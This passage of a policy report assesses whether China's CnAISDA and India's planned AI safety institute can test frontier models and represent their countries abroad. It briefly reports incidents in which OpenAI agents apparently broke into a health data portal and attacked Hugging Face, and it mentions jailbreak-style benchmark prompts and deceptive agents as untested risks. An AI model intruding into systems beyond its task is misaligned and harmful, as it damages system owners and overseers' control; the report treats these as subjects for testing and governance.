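In October 2025 Singer and colleagues judged that CnAISDA was "not yet set up" for significant independent work, including evaluations. The network sounded more ambitious in its statement after its July 2026 meeting, promising to promote safety standards and "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation". The word "continue" implies that the network thought it was already doing such research.

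The two statements are compatible. A network can advance research by holding a meeting where members compare methods, as CnAISDA did that evening. Yao presented Tsinghua's work, Xu Wei spoke about benchmarks and Xu Jia presented the maturity model. Each described what a team or institution had done, and the published account mentions no joint test, shared results or assignment from the network. The newer statement is a reason to keep watching CnAISDA, but it doesn't justify abandoning the older judgment.

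CnAISDA might test models privately and tell only the government, but the simpler explanation is that it has no joint testing programme. Even a secret programme would need people and computers, and the network has no publicly visible staff or budget. Its most capable members already publish frontier tests under their own names.

No evaluation results appear to have been published in CnAISDA's name between its launch and early December 2026. The closest thing is the revised set of commitments, which includes promises about testing but no tests. CnAISDA does not yet qualify as a network that repeatedly tests frontier models or assigns a member to do so. China is better placed than this suggests, because the Shanghai AI Laboratory can run serious tests once a model is public, and the Cyberspace Administration can see models before release.

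Even a modest joint exercise would be useful. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, two of the network's leading testers, both published tests of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, using different methods. The network could have asked them to test the same models and explain any differences. CAICT kept most of its results anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two agree on any model.

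## Can India's partner institutions test models?

India's safety institute had no publicly named partners in early December 2026, so there are none to assess. The nearest equivalents are the teams running the thirteen projects that the IndiaAI Mission funds under its Safe and Trusted AI pillar. The Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, repeated that total in October. Other Indian laboratories have also built tests for AI models, and the IT ministry published its own in July 2026. Most of this work concerns bias, fraud and harmful answers in Indian languages, and none of it appears to cover whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack or help somebody make a weapon.

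### The thirteen projects

Eight of the projects came from a first call in 2024. That call drew more than 2,000 proposals, according to *TRACK-LLM*, a web page by Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, the university that leads one of the eight. The Press Information Bureau has listed the eight and their aims. The other five came from the second call, and the bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) names their teams. Many of the teams work at Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's best-known public engineering universities. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), which sets technical standards for the telecommunications department, is a partner in three projects.

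| Project | Institutions | Call | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for assessing the fairness of AI models | IIIT Delhi, TEC | First | Evaluation |
| ParakhAI, audits that involve the public | CivicDataLab | First | Evaluation |
| Track-LLM, governance tests for uses of language models | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, TEC | First | Evaluation |
| Gender bias in language models for farming | Digital Futures Lab, Karya | Second | Evaluation |
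| Anvil, security testing of generative AI | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad | Second | Evaluation |
| Synthetic data and training methods that reduce bias | IIT Roorkee | First | Safeguard |
| Less biased AI for medical images and diagnosis | NIT Raipur | First | Safeguard |
| Privacy-preserving training that withstands attacks | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, TEC | First | Safeguard |
| Machine unlearning in generative models | IIT Jodhpur | First | Safeguard |
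| Explainable AI for analysing activity in crowds | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph | First | Security application |
| Saakshya, deepfake detection | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras | Second | Detector |
| AI Vishleshak, detection of deepfakes and forged signatures | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh's forensic service | Second | Detector |
| Real-time detection of fake voices | IIT Kharagpur | Second | Detector |

Only five of the thirteen teams are building ways to evaluate AI systems. Most of the others are trying to make AI less harmful or to detect harmful material made with it. The crowd project is harder to classify because its main product is a security system that can explain its conclusions.

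Some of the safeguards could also matter for powerful models. Machine unlearning removes the effect of chosen training data from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. IIT Jodhpur's team wants to do this in open-source generative models with as little loss of general performance as possible. In principle, the same method could remove dangerous biological knowledge from an open-weight model, though the official description does not mention this use.

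The privacy project works on federated learning, in which hospitals or banks train a shared model without pooling their records. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends back only its changes to the model. A dishonest participant can spoil the shared model by sending bad changes, and the team is designing methods that withstand this.

A deepfake detector examines a recording, so it reveals little about the model that produced it. But if a detector that had caught most fake voices began to miss those from a new model, that could give the police and banks a rough warning.

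### How the evaluation tools work

The fairness tool has the clearest method because it builds on an existing TEC standard. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) describes the standard as risk-based, with three steps. A developer first fills in a questionnaire about the risk of bias from the system's components, data and model. The second step is to prepare the fairness measures, and the third is to test the system for bias.

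For a bank's loan model, the developer might start by answering a questionnaire about where the past loan records came from. It might then compare approval rates for men and women with similar incomes, and finally run test applications through the model. The questionnaire is the weakness because it depends on the developer knowing its own data and being honest about it.

The standard would be much less useful for a chatbot. It covers data in tables and supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. A chatbot can insult one group, flatter another and give a third worse advice, and a single approval rate doesn't measure any of these. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025) recommends extending the standard to images, free text and large language models.

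Track-LLM is for language models, but the team is concerned mainly with how people use them. The same model might power a writing assistant and a health information service, and a wrong answer does far more damage in the second. The framework will cover five things:

- whether an examiner can trace the system's inputs and outputs
- how openly its makers describe its behaviour and limits
- the risks of using it in a particular setting
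- whether its answers suit the context
- whether the knowledge in them is reliable

This would help a state government decide whether to put a chatbot on its health website. But two years after the project was selected, Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham described it as still under development and had no results or tools to show. The university also warned readers not to treat the framework as official approval of any model.

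CivicDataLab's *ParakhAI* sets out a cycle of public consultation, development, deployment and assessment for systems that decide about benefits, punishments or opportunities. The process relies on the people those decisions affect. A farmer wrongly rejected by a welfare system may notice a fault that no benchmark tests for. CivicDataLab plans to adapt the process to people's language, digital skills and smartphone access, because otherwise the audits would mostly reach the people least likely to suffer from a bad decision.

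Anvil sounds closest to the British institute's cyber work. The official announcement gives little more than the tool's name and purpose, but the name describes penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. For example, a tester might try to trick a bank's AI helpline into revealing another customer's records. The British tests were meant to find out whether a model could break into a system like the bank's by itself. The two kinds of test need some of the same skills, so the Anvil team could probably learn to do both.

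### Has India produced a safety benchmark?

Mayank Vatsa, a senior professor at IIT Jodhpur who works on AI, said in October 2026 that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". According to Business Standard, he added that none of the scientific models use benchmarks developed independently in India. His own institute leads two of the thirteen projects that the Mission funds.

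Taken literally, the claim is wrong. A month earlier, *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) had presented a safety benchmark in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, and two of the five researchers work at Vatsa's institute. The year before, AI4Bharat, a research laboratory at IIT Madras, had built INDIC-BIAS, a benchmark of social bias. *FairI Tales* (2025), the paper on the benchmark, describes more than 20,000 hand-checked scenario templates about caste, religion, region and tribe. The team tried them on 14 popular models, which were biased against marginalised groups and repeated common stereotypes.

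*BharatBBQ* (Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya, 2025) adapts an established American bias benchmark to India. AI4Bharat is also developing a wider set of tests. One concern, according to *Marking benchmarks* (2026), an article in IIT Madras's magazine Shaastra, is whether models built in the West can recognise common Indian frauds, such as scams involving one-time passwords. Some work on Indian languages provides safeguards rather than tests, such as *IndicGuard* (2026), which offers a dataset and filter models that intercept unsafe content.

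One of the largest benchmarks for Indian languages, *IndicSafe*, comes from the United States, where Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) work at Oracle America. It tested ten models on 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged whether each answer was safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. A prompt received the same label in all the languages only 12.8 per cent of the time.

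That figure sounds worse than it is, because a single different label among twelve counts as disagreement. If each answer independently had an 84 per cent chance of receiving the usual label, all twelve would match only about 12 or 13 per cent of the time. A refusal in Tamil and a harmless answer in Hindi also count as different, though both are safe. The judge also made mistakes, and agreed only moderately well with the human annotators who checked a sample. The more worrying result is that nearly one answer in five was unsafe.

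More plausibly, Vatsa may have meant that leading developers do not use Indian benchmarks. The download count for INDIC-BIAS is slight evidence for this, since its page on AIKosh, the government's data portal, recorded only ten. But researchers can probably get the benchmark elsewhere, so the count reflects use of the portal more than use of the benchmark.

He may also have been stressing the word "independently", since several of the Indian benchmarks adapt foreign designs or depend on foreign models. But testers everywhere borrow methods, which makes results easier to compare. His complaint is strongest if it concerns severe risks, because India seems to have no benchmark of its own for cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. The official safety institute has not published any benchmarks.

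### The ministry's own test

The ministry had already published a benchmark three months before Vatsa spoke. MeitY's *Inspect India Evals* (2026) presents six sets of questions that run on Inspect, the British institute's free software. They cover academic knowledge in English and 15 other languages, social bias, harmful requests in several languages, prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, Indian culture, and the country's digital public services.

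The most original questions cover public services such as Aadhaar, the biometric identity system, and UPI, the instant payment system. A model should refuse to help forge an Aadhaar document but should explain how to enrol. Refusing to explain enrolment is also a failure, because the people who most need a clear answer are often elderly, rural or using a digital service for the first time.

The ministry tried the benchmark on five open-weight models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The pilot used five samples per test for each model, for a total of 150 runs. All five models refused every harmful request in the multilingual test. This is weak evidence of safety, because a model that refused only 80 per cent of such requests would still refuse all five requests in its sample about a third of the time.

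On the public services test, Google's Gemma 2 and the Indian company Sarvam's model answered every question correctly, while a small version of DeepSeek's R1 got one question in five right. The ministry calculated a probability of 0.048 that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, and called the result significant. But it compared the best and worst models on five tests and did not correct for making five comparisons. A standard correction would require a probability below 0.01. The result justifies asking R1 more questions, but not yet concluding that it is worse.

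There are other signs of haste. The summary gives the two best models 80 per cent each on a combined fairness index, but the results table gives 83.1 and 76.6. In the knowledge test, R1 scored 66.7 per cent in Assamese, which is impossible with five questions, so the scoring probably left out some of its answers. This may have inflated the model's results, which were the best by a wide margin. The bias test has the same name as the benchmark by Tomar and colleagues, but the ministry's references omit their work, and it is unclear whether the ministry used their questions.

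The ministry calls these results preliminary and asks for at least 50 samples per test. It has more than 825 questions and has published the code, so anybody could run a larger version. The paper carries the ministry's name, so by the standard for a network's work it counts as a sign of what the institute could do, not as the institute's first test. If the institute had a university partner, it could assign the larger version as that partner's first task.

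### What frontier testing would need

The hardest part of repeating the British cyber tests for an Indian team would be getting a version of a closed model without safeguards. India does not appear to have an agreement with any American developer to supply one.

Such an agreement might not be enough either. Lalitagauri Kulkarni's Business Standard column *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) describes how the United States imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026. The company had to restrict access by foreign nationals and suspended the models. Less than two weeks later, it restored access to more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions. An Indian tester partway through an evaluation that month would have lost access because of a decision in Washington, even if Anthropic had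 promised to provide it.

In mid-2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. An Indian laboratory could therefore use them to study abilities close to the frontier without a foreign agreement, if it had the equipment and people.

India has the equipment, but nobody seems to have set any of it aside for safety testing. By August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million hours of subsidised processor time for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), an ANI report. That is roughly 1,000 processors running day and night for a year. IndiaAI also offered computing to applicants in its second call for safety projects, so those teams may be able to get some. But they would be asking for it alongside companies building models, which the Mission is also meant to support.

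MeitY's pilot ran on a single processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for a compressed model of 32 billion parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, compressed to the same degree, would need about 500 gigabytes, or at least 13 such processors, just to load. Long attempts by AI agents would then occupy those processors for hours at a time.

India has not announced a secure facility for this work. The teams that check chatbots for bias do not need one, since the worst result is an offensive answer. An agent with internet access and no safeguards is more dangerous, as the British institute's accident during a cyber test showed. An Indian university that copied the British method without the newer precautions would take a serious risk. It would also need to decide in advance whom to call if something went wrong.

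Staff with the right skills may be the hardest thing to find quickly. The thirteen teams include specialists in bias, image forensics and privacy, but only Anvil's work is mainly about attacking AI systems. The government also has cyber experts at CERT-In, its computer emergency response team. CERT-In issued advice on attacks against AI in May 2023 and launched a certificate for AI security professionals in September 2024, according to the government text on Vikaspedia. Certificate holders would not be ready to build a range like the British one, but a joint team from CERT-In and the Anvil project would be a sensible place to start.

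### Applications or frontier models

The government could reply that it does not need to do any of this. In September 2026, IT ministry sources told the Press Trust of India news agency that India had always aimed to build applications and models that work for its people, not necessarily frontier models (Business Standard, *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications*, 2026). The sources said India had no reason to pause its research because "we are not at the frontier end of it."

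This is a good answer to the question the sources faced, whether India should slow down as some AI researchers wanted. It is also a fair defence of how the Mission has spent its small safety budget. Hundreds of millions of Indians could encounter a biased or easily manipulated chatbot when they apply for a benefit or pay a bill. Britain and the United States already test frontier models, and India can read what they publish.

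But the argument does not justify skipping frontier model tests altogether. A criminal can use an American or Chinese model to attack an Indian bank. Kulkarni names UPI, telecommunications and health care among the systems at stake, and notes that India's central bank has identified AI as a new kind of operational risk. Foreign test results may not help much with these systems, because a simulated British company network is a poor stand-in for India's payment system. An application built for Indian users may also run on a foreign frontier model and share its weaknesses.

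The projects therefore leave several risks without any known Indian test, including attacks on payment and health systems by AI agents, expert help with biological or chemical weapons, and agents that deceive their operators or act beyond their instructions. The ministry's sources pointed out that Indian organisations must already report cyber incidents, including those involving AI agents. The ministry was tightening the rules on how quickly they must report and what a report must contain. That should help the government respond, but only after an attack has happened.

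Pressure for more testing grew during the year. In April Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, at first giving access only to selected organisations. In August Kulkarni wrote that the lesson for India was to build institutions that could assess such models and decide when they were safe enough for Indian conditions. An opinion article in Hindustan Times on 1 October warned that if India waited, others would define AI safety for India and the rest of the developing world.

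Officials were also sounding more worried. Two weeks after the ministry's sources had distinguished between applications and frontier models, Shrivastava said in a speech that Mythos and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed a dire need for proper regulation and guardrails. The Business Standard account of the speech includes no plan to test such models in India. The Mission chose all thirteen of its projects before Mythos appeared, so the next round will give the first real sign of whether its priorities have changed.

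## Can these bodies speak for their countries abroad?

Safety institutes do much of their joint work through the International Network, and neither China nor India belongs to it. Both governments are still active in AI diplomacy. India hosted a world summit on AI in February 2026, and China agreed with the United States that September to set up an alert channel for AI incidents. But ministers and officials represented them on both occasions. CnAISDA claims to represent China abroad, yet it has no visible part in the channel, and India's institute does not appear to have signed or joined anything.

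### The International Network

The Network has had the same ten members since it formed in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. By July 2025 they had run three joint testing exercises. That December they met in San Diego, dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the group's name and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name refers to measurement and evaluation, a narrower aim that is probably easier to accept for governments that dislike talking about safety.

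According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members later agreed in San Diego that testers should decide what a test is for before designing it, publish enough detail for others to repeat it, and state how uncertain the results are. They did not agree on how much to publish when the details could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

The Network finished its first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in the summer of 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the document covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping proper logs. Comparability is perhaps the most useful of these topics, because two laboratories can test the same model and get different scores if one allows more attempts or gives partial credit.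 A shared reporting rule should catch cases like the Shanghai AI Laboratory's cyber scores, which seem to include partial credit that its formula leaves out. Chinese and Indian testers can read the guidance, but their countries were not among the members that wrote it.

Both of AISI's accounts list the ten members and no observers. Individual Chinese experts joined some sessions of the first meeting in 2024, and industry and civil society groups attended the Seoul meeting, so outsiders can attend without their country having any status there. No new member seems to have been announced since the Seoul meeting.

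Organisational form cannot explain why the Chinese and Indian bodies are absent from the Network. France's institute is also a network, and in 2026 it published advice for the group on what evaluators should test first when money and time are short. Kenya is a member, so membership is not limited to rich countries. In China's case the obstacle is probably political. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, promised in February that CAISI would keep advocating for US interests in the Network. An American government that sees the Network as a place to advance its interests would need persuading to admit its main rival.

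India's absence is harder to explain. AISI and NIST announced that the Network's discussions would continue at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, so India was due to host a group that it had not joined. India may be absent because its institute is unfinished, but the European Union takes part through its AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, and India could presumably take part through MeitY. Some Indian officials and companies also suspected in 2024 that a safety institute was mainly a Western idea, and joining a group led by Britain might seem to confirm this.

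Whatever the reason for India's absence, both India and the international network's members lose by it. The members agreed in San Diego that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. But their joint tests in Hindi and Telugu did not include India.

### What CnAISDA has said and hosted

CnAISDA set out its views most fully in the six-point initiative it put forward in Paris in 2025. The initiative places the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, gives safety institutes a supporting role, and calls for early warning thresholds for catastrophic risks. MIRI quotes the network's view that AI governance is "vital to the future of humanity".

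The point about the UN is standard Chinese policy. Singer and colleagues note that China has traditionally preferred to deal with such matters at the UN, and read CnAISDA as a sign that it is now willing to talk about frontier AI elsewhere too. The initiative allows for both, since it keeps the UN in the leading role and gives China a reason to talk to institutes in London or Singapore in the meantime.

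The thresholds are the most useful part of the initiative. They resemble the Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow lines, which mark when a developer should add safeguards. Such lines are much harder to apply between countries, which must agree on the test, trust whoever runs it and decide what each must do when a model crosses a line. A list of six principles cannot settle these questions, and no foreign institute appears to have adopted the proposal.

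The Paris launch focused less on safety than the initiative did. The event's theme was progress in AI technology and its application, and one stated aim was to help all countries benefit from AI. More than 60 experts took part and over 140,000 people watched online, according to the Institute for AI International Governance. Among foreign organisations, it names universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, but no safety institute.

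One of the foreign speakers, Duncan Cass-Beggs, gave a good argument for including China. He directs a programme on global AI risks at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. He said that governments can handle deepfakes and misinformation mostly at home, but that preventing a loss of control over frontier AI depends on coordination among the few countries that have the technology. He thought a global network of safety institutes could be the foundation for that coordination. If Cass-Beggs is right, a Network without China has a serious gap. His argument also counts against putting the UN at the centre of work on catastrophic risk, since nearly 200 governments would take a long time to agree on a threshold that concerns developers in two or three of them.

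The network's next large event was in July 2025, when it held the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there about the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, so the organisers are unlikely to have given a plenary to a group the government disliked.

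Singer and colleagues had called that conference an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home, based on how seriously top leaders dealt with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. The results were mixed. The conference produced a Global AI Governance Action Plan with detailed safety proposals, but Concordia AI could not tell how it would be carried out. The companies' revised commitments were released at CnAISDA's own session, but they are voluntary.

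In July 2026 CnAISDA returned to the conference and held a smaller, closed meeting. The Institute for AI International Governance counted more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants. They included members of conference delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies in China. They discussed how to evaluate frontier models, whether countries could recognise one another's standards, and what safety research institutions are for.

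This is a better audience than the one in Paris, because embassy officials report to their governments. But conference delegates may be professors or company executives, and the institute does not report that any foreign safety institute sent staff. Meeting behind closed doors may have allowed franker conversation, but it also means that outsiders know little about what the visitors said or whether anyone agreed to anything.

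Andrew Yao opened the evening by naming three risks: misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion", presumably meaning that people lose the habit of thinking for themselves. He argued that open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations would build trust. The network's members could act on this without waiting for other countries. CAICT, for example, could name the models in its test results.

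### Does CnAISDA speak for the state?

The Chinese network's organisers say that it speaks for China abroad. In Paris they presented it as "representing the Chinese side" in dialogue with safety institutes and as having the government's support. The account of the July 2026 meeting again describes it as "representing China". Singer and colleagues judged its leaders' claims to government backing credible but could not establish the exact relationship. They also concluded that speaking for China abroad was the network's main function.

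The vagueness has some advantages. A professor can suggest a definition of "loss of control" and drop it later, whereas a diplomat has to clear the wording with several ministries first. Foreigners can hear what Chinese experts think, and the government can adopt the good ideas and disown the others. Many countries use academics in this way.

As a network, CnAISDA may be unable to keep promises it makes abroad. Suppose the British institute asks CnAISDA to warn it if Chinese testers find that an open-weight model can attack power stations. The network's experts might agree in good faith, but they could not oblige the Shanghai AI Laboratory to tell them about such a finding, or stop a ministry from classifying it. No foreign institute has publicly signed an agreement with CnAISDA, so nobody outside has tested whether it can keep one.

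The Chinese government uses other channels to seek international commitments on AI. In July 2025 it proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, though Concordia AI found the details vague at the time. Xi Jinping repeated the proposal to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. According to Concordia AI, he described a World AI Cooperation Organization that would work on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The organisation launched in July 2026 with 29 members.

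That is nearly three times the membership of the International Network, whose members compare ways of testing models. The new organisation has a much wider agenda, in which development comes first, and it is too young to judge. Only governments could have founded it, but CnAISDA could give it technical advice, and the work of CnAISDA's members on standards would be an obvious contribution. There is no public sign yet that CnAISDA has been asked to help.

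### The US-China safety channel

The American and Chinese governments began talking about AI before CnAISDA existed. Most of the history in the table below comes from Chen (2026), *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, a piece from Chinese state television.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The two presidents meet in San Francisco, after which their governments agree to hold talks on AI |
| 14 May 2024 | The first round takes place in Geneva |
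| November 2024 | In Lima, the presidents affirm that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Donald Trump visits Beijing, and the two sides agree to hold government talks on AI |
| September 2026 | Officials discuss AI during trade talks in the United States |
| 26 September 2026 | China and the United States announce a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
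| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

Trade officials brought about the September agreement. China's commerce ministry called the AI session the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng had spent eight hours in New York with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer.

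Each government published its own version of the result, and ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They match closely, except that the American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for the technology, and puts the next exchange "by November", where the Chinese text has "in November". Neither quoted passage mentions a safety institute.

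Huxiu connects the agreement with a cancelled American boarding of a Chinese cargo ship. In the spring of 2026 an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to assess the ship, and the chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as parts for nuclear weapons bound for Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and had the boarding called off. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September, two days before the talks in New York. Neither government has linked the two, and the May agreement to hold talks came before CNN's report, so the timing is at most weak evidence of a connection.

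Still, the case is useful for thinking about who should answer the telephone. In such an incident, a warning has to reach somebody who can turn ships and aircraft around within minutes. Neither a professor at Tsinghua nor anybody at the British or American safety institutes can do this.

Other incidents would need technical experts. According to the state television piece, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in June 2026. The company did not notice until August and told the Australians on 10 September. If the same thing happened between the United States and China, the developer would have to discover the intrusion and tell its own government, which would then use the channel. The receiving government would want experts to work out what the agent had done and whether it might still be running somewhere. CnAISDA's members could do that, though the government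 could just as easily ask one of them directly.

It is unclear how much of the channel exists. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese state television that he understood it was already running. A week earlier, Huxiu thought it was still a concept, and noted that China had not said who would operate its end and that the two sides had yet to agree on who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. By mid-November public statements still did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Rudd may have had private information, but his remark is second-hand.

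CnAISDA had called for the missing thresholds in Paris. The network has an obvious opportunity to help define them, since its experts have thought about the problem and officials have not yet solved it. But a government that let academics define a reportable incident would give up control over when it has to admit to one.

China has not named the department in charge either. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible Chinese department but did not name it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

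### What came of the November round

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command. Testing before release is a safety institute's work, so one might have expected CnAISDA or one of its members to appear in this exchange.

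Afterwards, on 20 November, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "no major military operation" starting without a human. The second version would leave room for a machine to decide on a small strike by itself. This is also only the American account of the agreement.

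The Chinese and US presidents seem to have differed on wider cooperation. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

It is not clear whether officials also held the separate dialogue that the two governments had promised for November. On 24 November, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still described the dialogue as due that month. Abiri thought the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. No account of an exchange on testing had appeared by early December. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

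None of these reports mentions CnAISDA. Xue Lan advises the State Council, and he or others may have privately helped prepare the Chinese position, but they would have done so as government advisers. Asia Society does count the network among the Chinese bodies with a stake in the talks. If the two governments ever do compare testing methods, the commerce ministry will need technical people, and CnAISDA's members are among the few in China who have published such tests.

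Academics have held separate talks for years. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which co-hosted CnAISDA's 2026 meeting, held the 13th round of its dialogue with American experts in Dubai in November 2025. More than 30 people, including the former senior Pentagon official Colin Kahl, worked through scenarios to see how each side would grade the risks and what each meant by "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). Shared definitions would help the people who run the incident channel. However, the dialogue predates CnAISDA and did not depend on its name.

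### The Entity List problem

BAAI is on the US Entity List, which makes technical cooperation with the network harder. The restriction generally covers American goods, software and unpublished technology, even when someone in another country passes them on. It mostly does not cover published research.

An American evaluator could point BAAI to a public benchmark without much worry, but would need a licence to send it the private files that a joint test of severe risks would involve. The best tests for dangerous abilities are often private, because a developer could train a model on published questions and because questions about making weapons are dangerous in themselves. Canada's safety institute made a similar argument to the International Network in 2026, when it recommended being open about methods while withholding sensitive biological and cyber material.

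The Americans could work with a member that is not on the list, such as Tsinghua, but they would have to be sure that it kept the files from BAAI. The two share a network, a city and many personal connections. CnAISDA has no authority over its members, so it could not give a convincing guarantee. A network of legally separate members can limit the damage from a sanction on one of them only if it can show that they are separate in practice.

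Countries other than the United States have more freedom to work with Chinese testers. Singapore has done joint work with BAAI and belongs to the International Network. It is therefore well placed to pass methods between the Chinese testers and the network's ten members, provided it uses its own tools or published ones.

### Who speaks for India

The Indian government speaks for the country on AI. Ministers and IndiaAI officials did so at the summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and the government represented India at the UN's dialogue on AI governance in Geneva that July. Indian ministers and officials have clearer authority than CnAISDA's professors, because a minister can make a promise and order a department to keep it.

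The summit's main product for testers was the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical resources, tools, benchmarks and good practice. India's prime minister and another head of government later issued a joint statement supporting cooperation on evaluating models and assessing their capabilities. According to the Indian Prime Minister's Office, the two leaders encouraged "relevant institutions" to explore working together through the Commons. MeitY's own benchmark would be a sensible addition to the Commons.

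The two leaders also recognised that frontier models have advanced cyber capabilities, which can help defenders and create new risks. India's IT ministry was not willing to concede as much in September, when its sources stressed that the country was building applications and was not at the frontier. This recognition would give an Indian safety institute good grounds to ask to test such models, or at least to see other countries' results.

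India's broader message abroad is about access to AI. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN has argued that countries can close the AI gap between them if each has computing power, data, skills and safety. It cited the nearly 300 open-source models and more than 2,000 datasets that India hosts, and India's plans to train about 10 million people a year. Many developing countries probably find this message more attractive than a debate about loss of control, and it may help explain why India has been in no hurry to join a group devoted to measurement.

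India does join technical groups when a suitable body exists. In September 2025 it joined a global network of health regulators that share information on the safe use of AI in medicine. The Indian partners were IndiaAI and a digital health institute of the Indian Council of Medical Research (HealthAI, 2025). The safety institute was not listed as a partner.

No agreement, membership or joint test in the institute's own name has become public since, and by early December 2026 it had probably still not been formally set up. For now, a foreign institute proposing a joint test would be dealing with MeitY, which could agree but would then have to find a laboratory to do the work.

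In October 2026, less than two weeks after China and the United States announced their dialogue, Sudeep Shrivastava of the IndiaAI Mission told a conference in New Delhi that India must be part of talks on regulating AI safety. Washington and Beijing have little reason to add a third party to a channel they have barely set up. A seat in the International Network would be easier to get, and India could offer the network's members the people they lack to judge a model's answers in a dozen Indian languages.

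## Who is answerable for what each network does?

A foreign institute that runs a joint test with China's or India's safety body needs to know who will put things right if a result leaks or turns out to be wrong. It is unclear who, if anyone, directs either body day to day. India's institute is under the IT ministry (MeitY), whose ministers answer questions in Parliament. CnAISDA has the Chinese government's backing, but no ministry has publicly taken charge of it.

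| Question | CnAISDA | IndiaAI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a named head? | No director publicly known | Unclear; the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer has spoken about it |
| Does it exist in law? | No known legal form | Probably awaiting formal constitution |
| Does it have its own budget? | None as of October 2025 | No separate line in the Mission's budget |
| To whom does it report? | No superior publicly named | The IndiaAI Mission, and through it MeitY |
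| Who can question it in public? | Nobody with a clear right to an answer | Members of Parliament, through MeitY's ministers |

### Government backing without a named ministry

When Fu Ying announced CnAISDA in February 2025, she wrote that it was "established with government support". The phrase does not specify which part of the government gave the support, or whether it was money, permission or an instruction. In June, Singer and colleagues suggested that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, might be behind the network, because it had recently taken a larger role in AI policy. By October they had reported in AI Frontiers that a commission official had publicly confirmed the government's backing.

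That makes state approval close to certain, and it fits their guess about the commission. But an official can vouch for a network without being able to replace its leaders or change its work. The members still answer to different ministries.

CnAISDA's leaders are also hard to identify. In February 2025 DigiChina had to guess who they were from the list of speakers at the network's launch, and no director seems to have been identified since. DigiChina also found no clear sign that CnAISDA was a formal government office.

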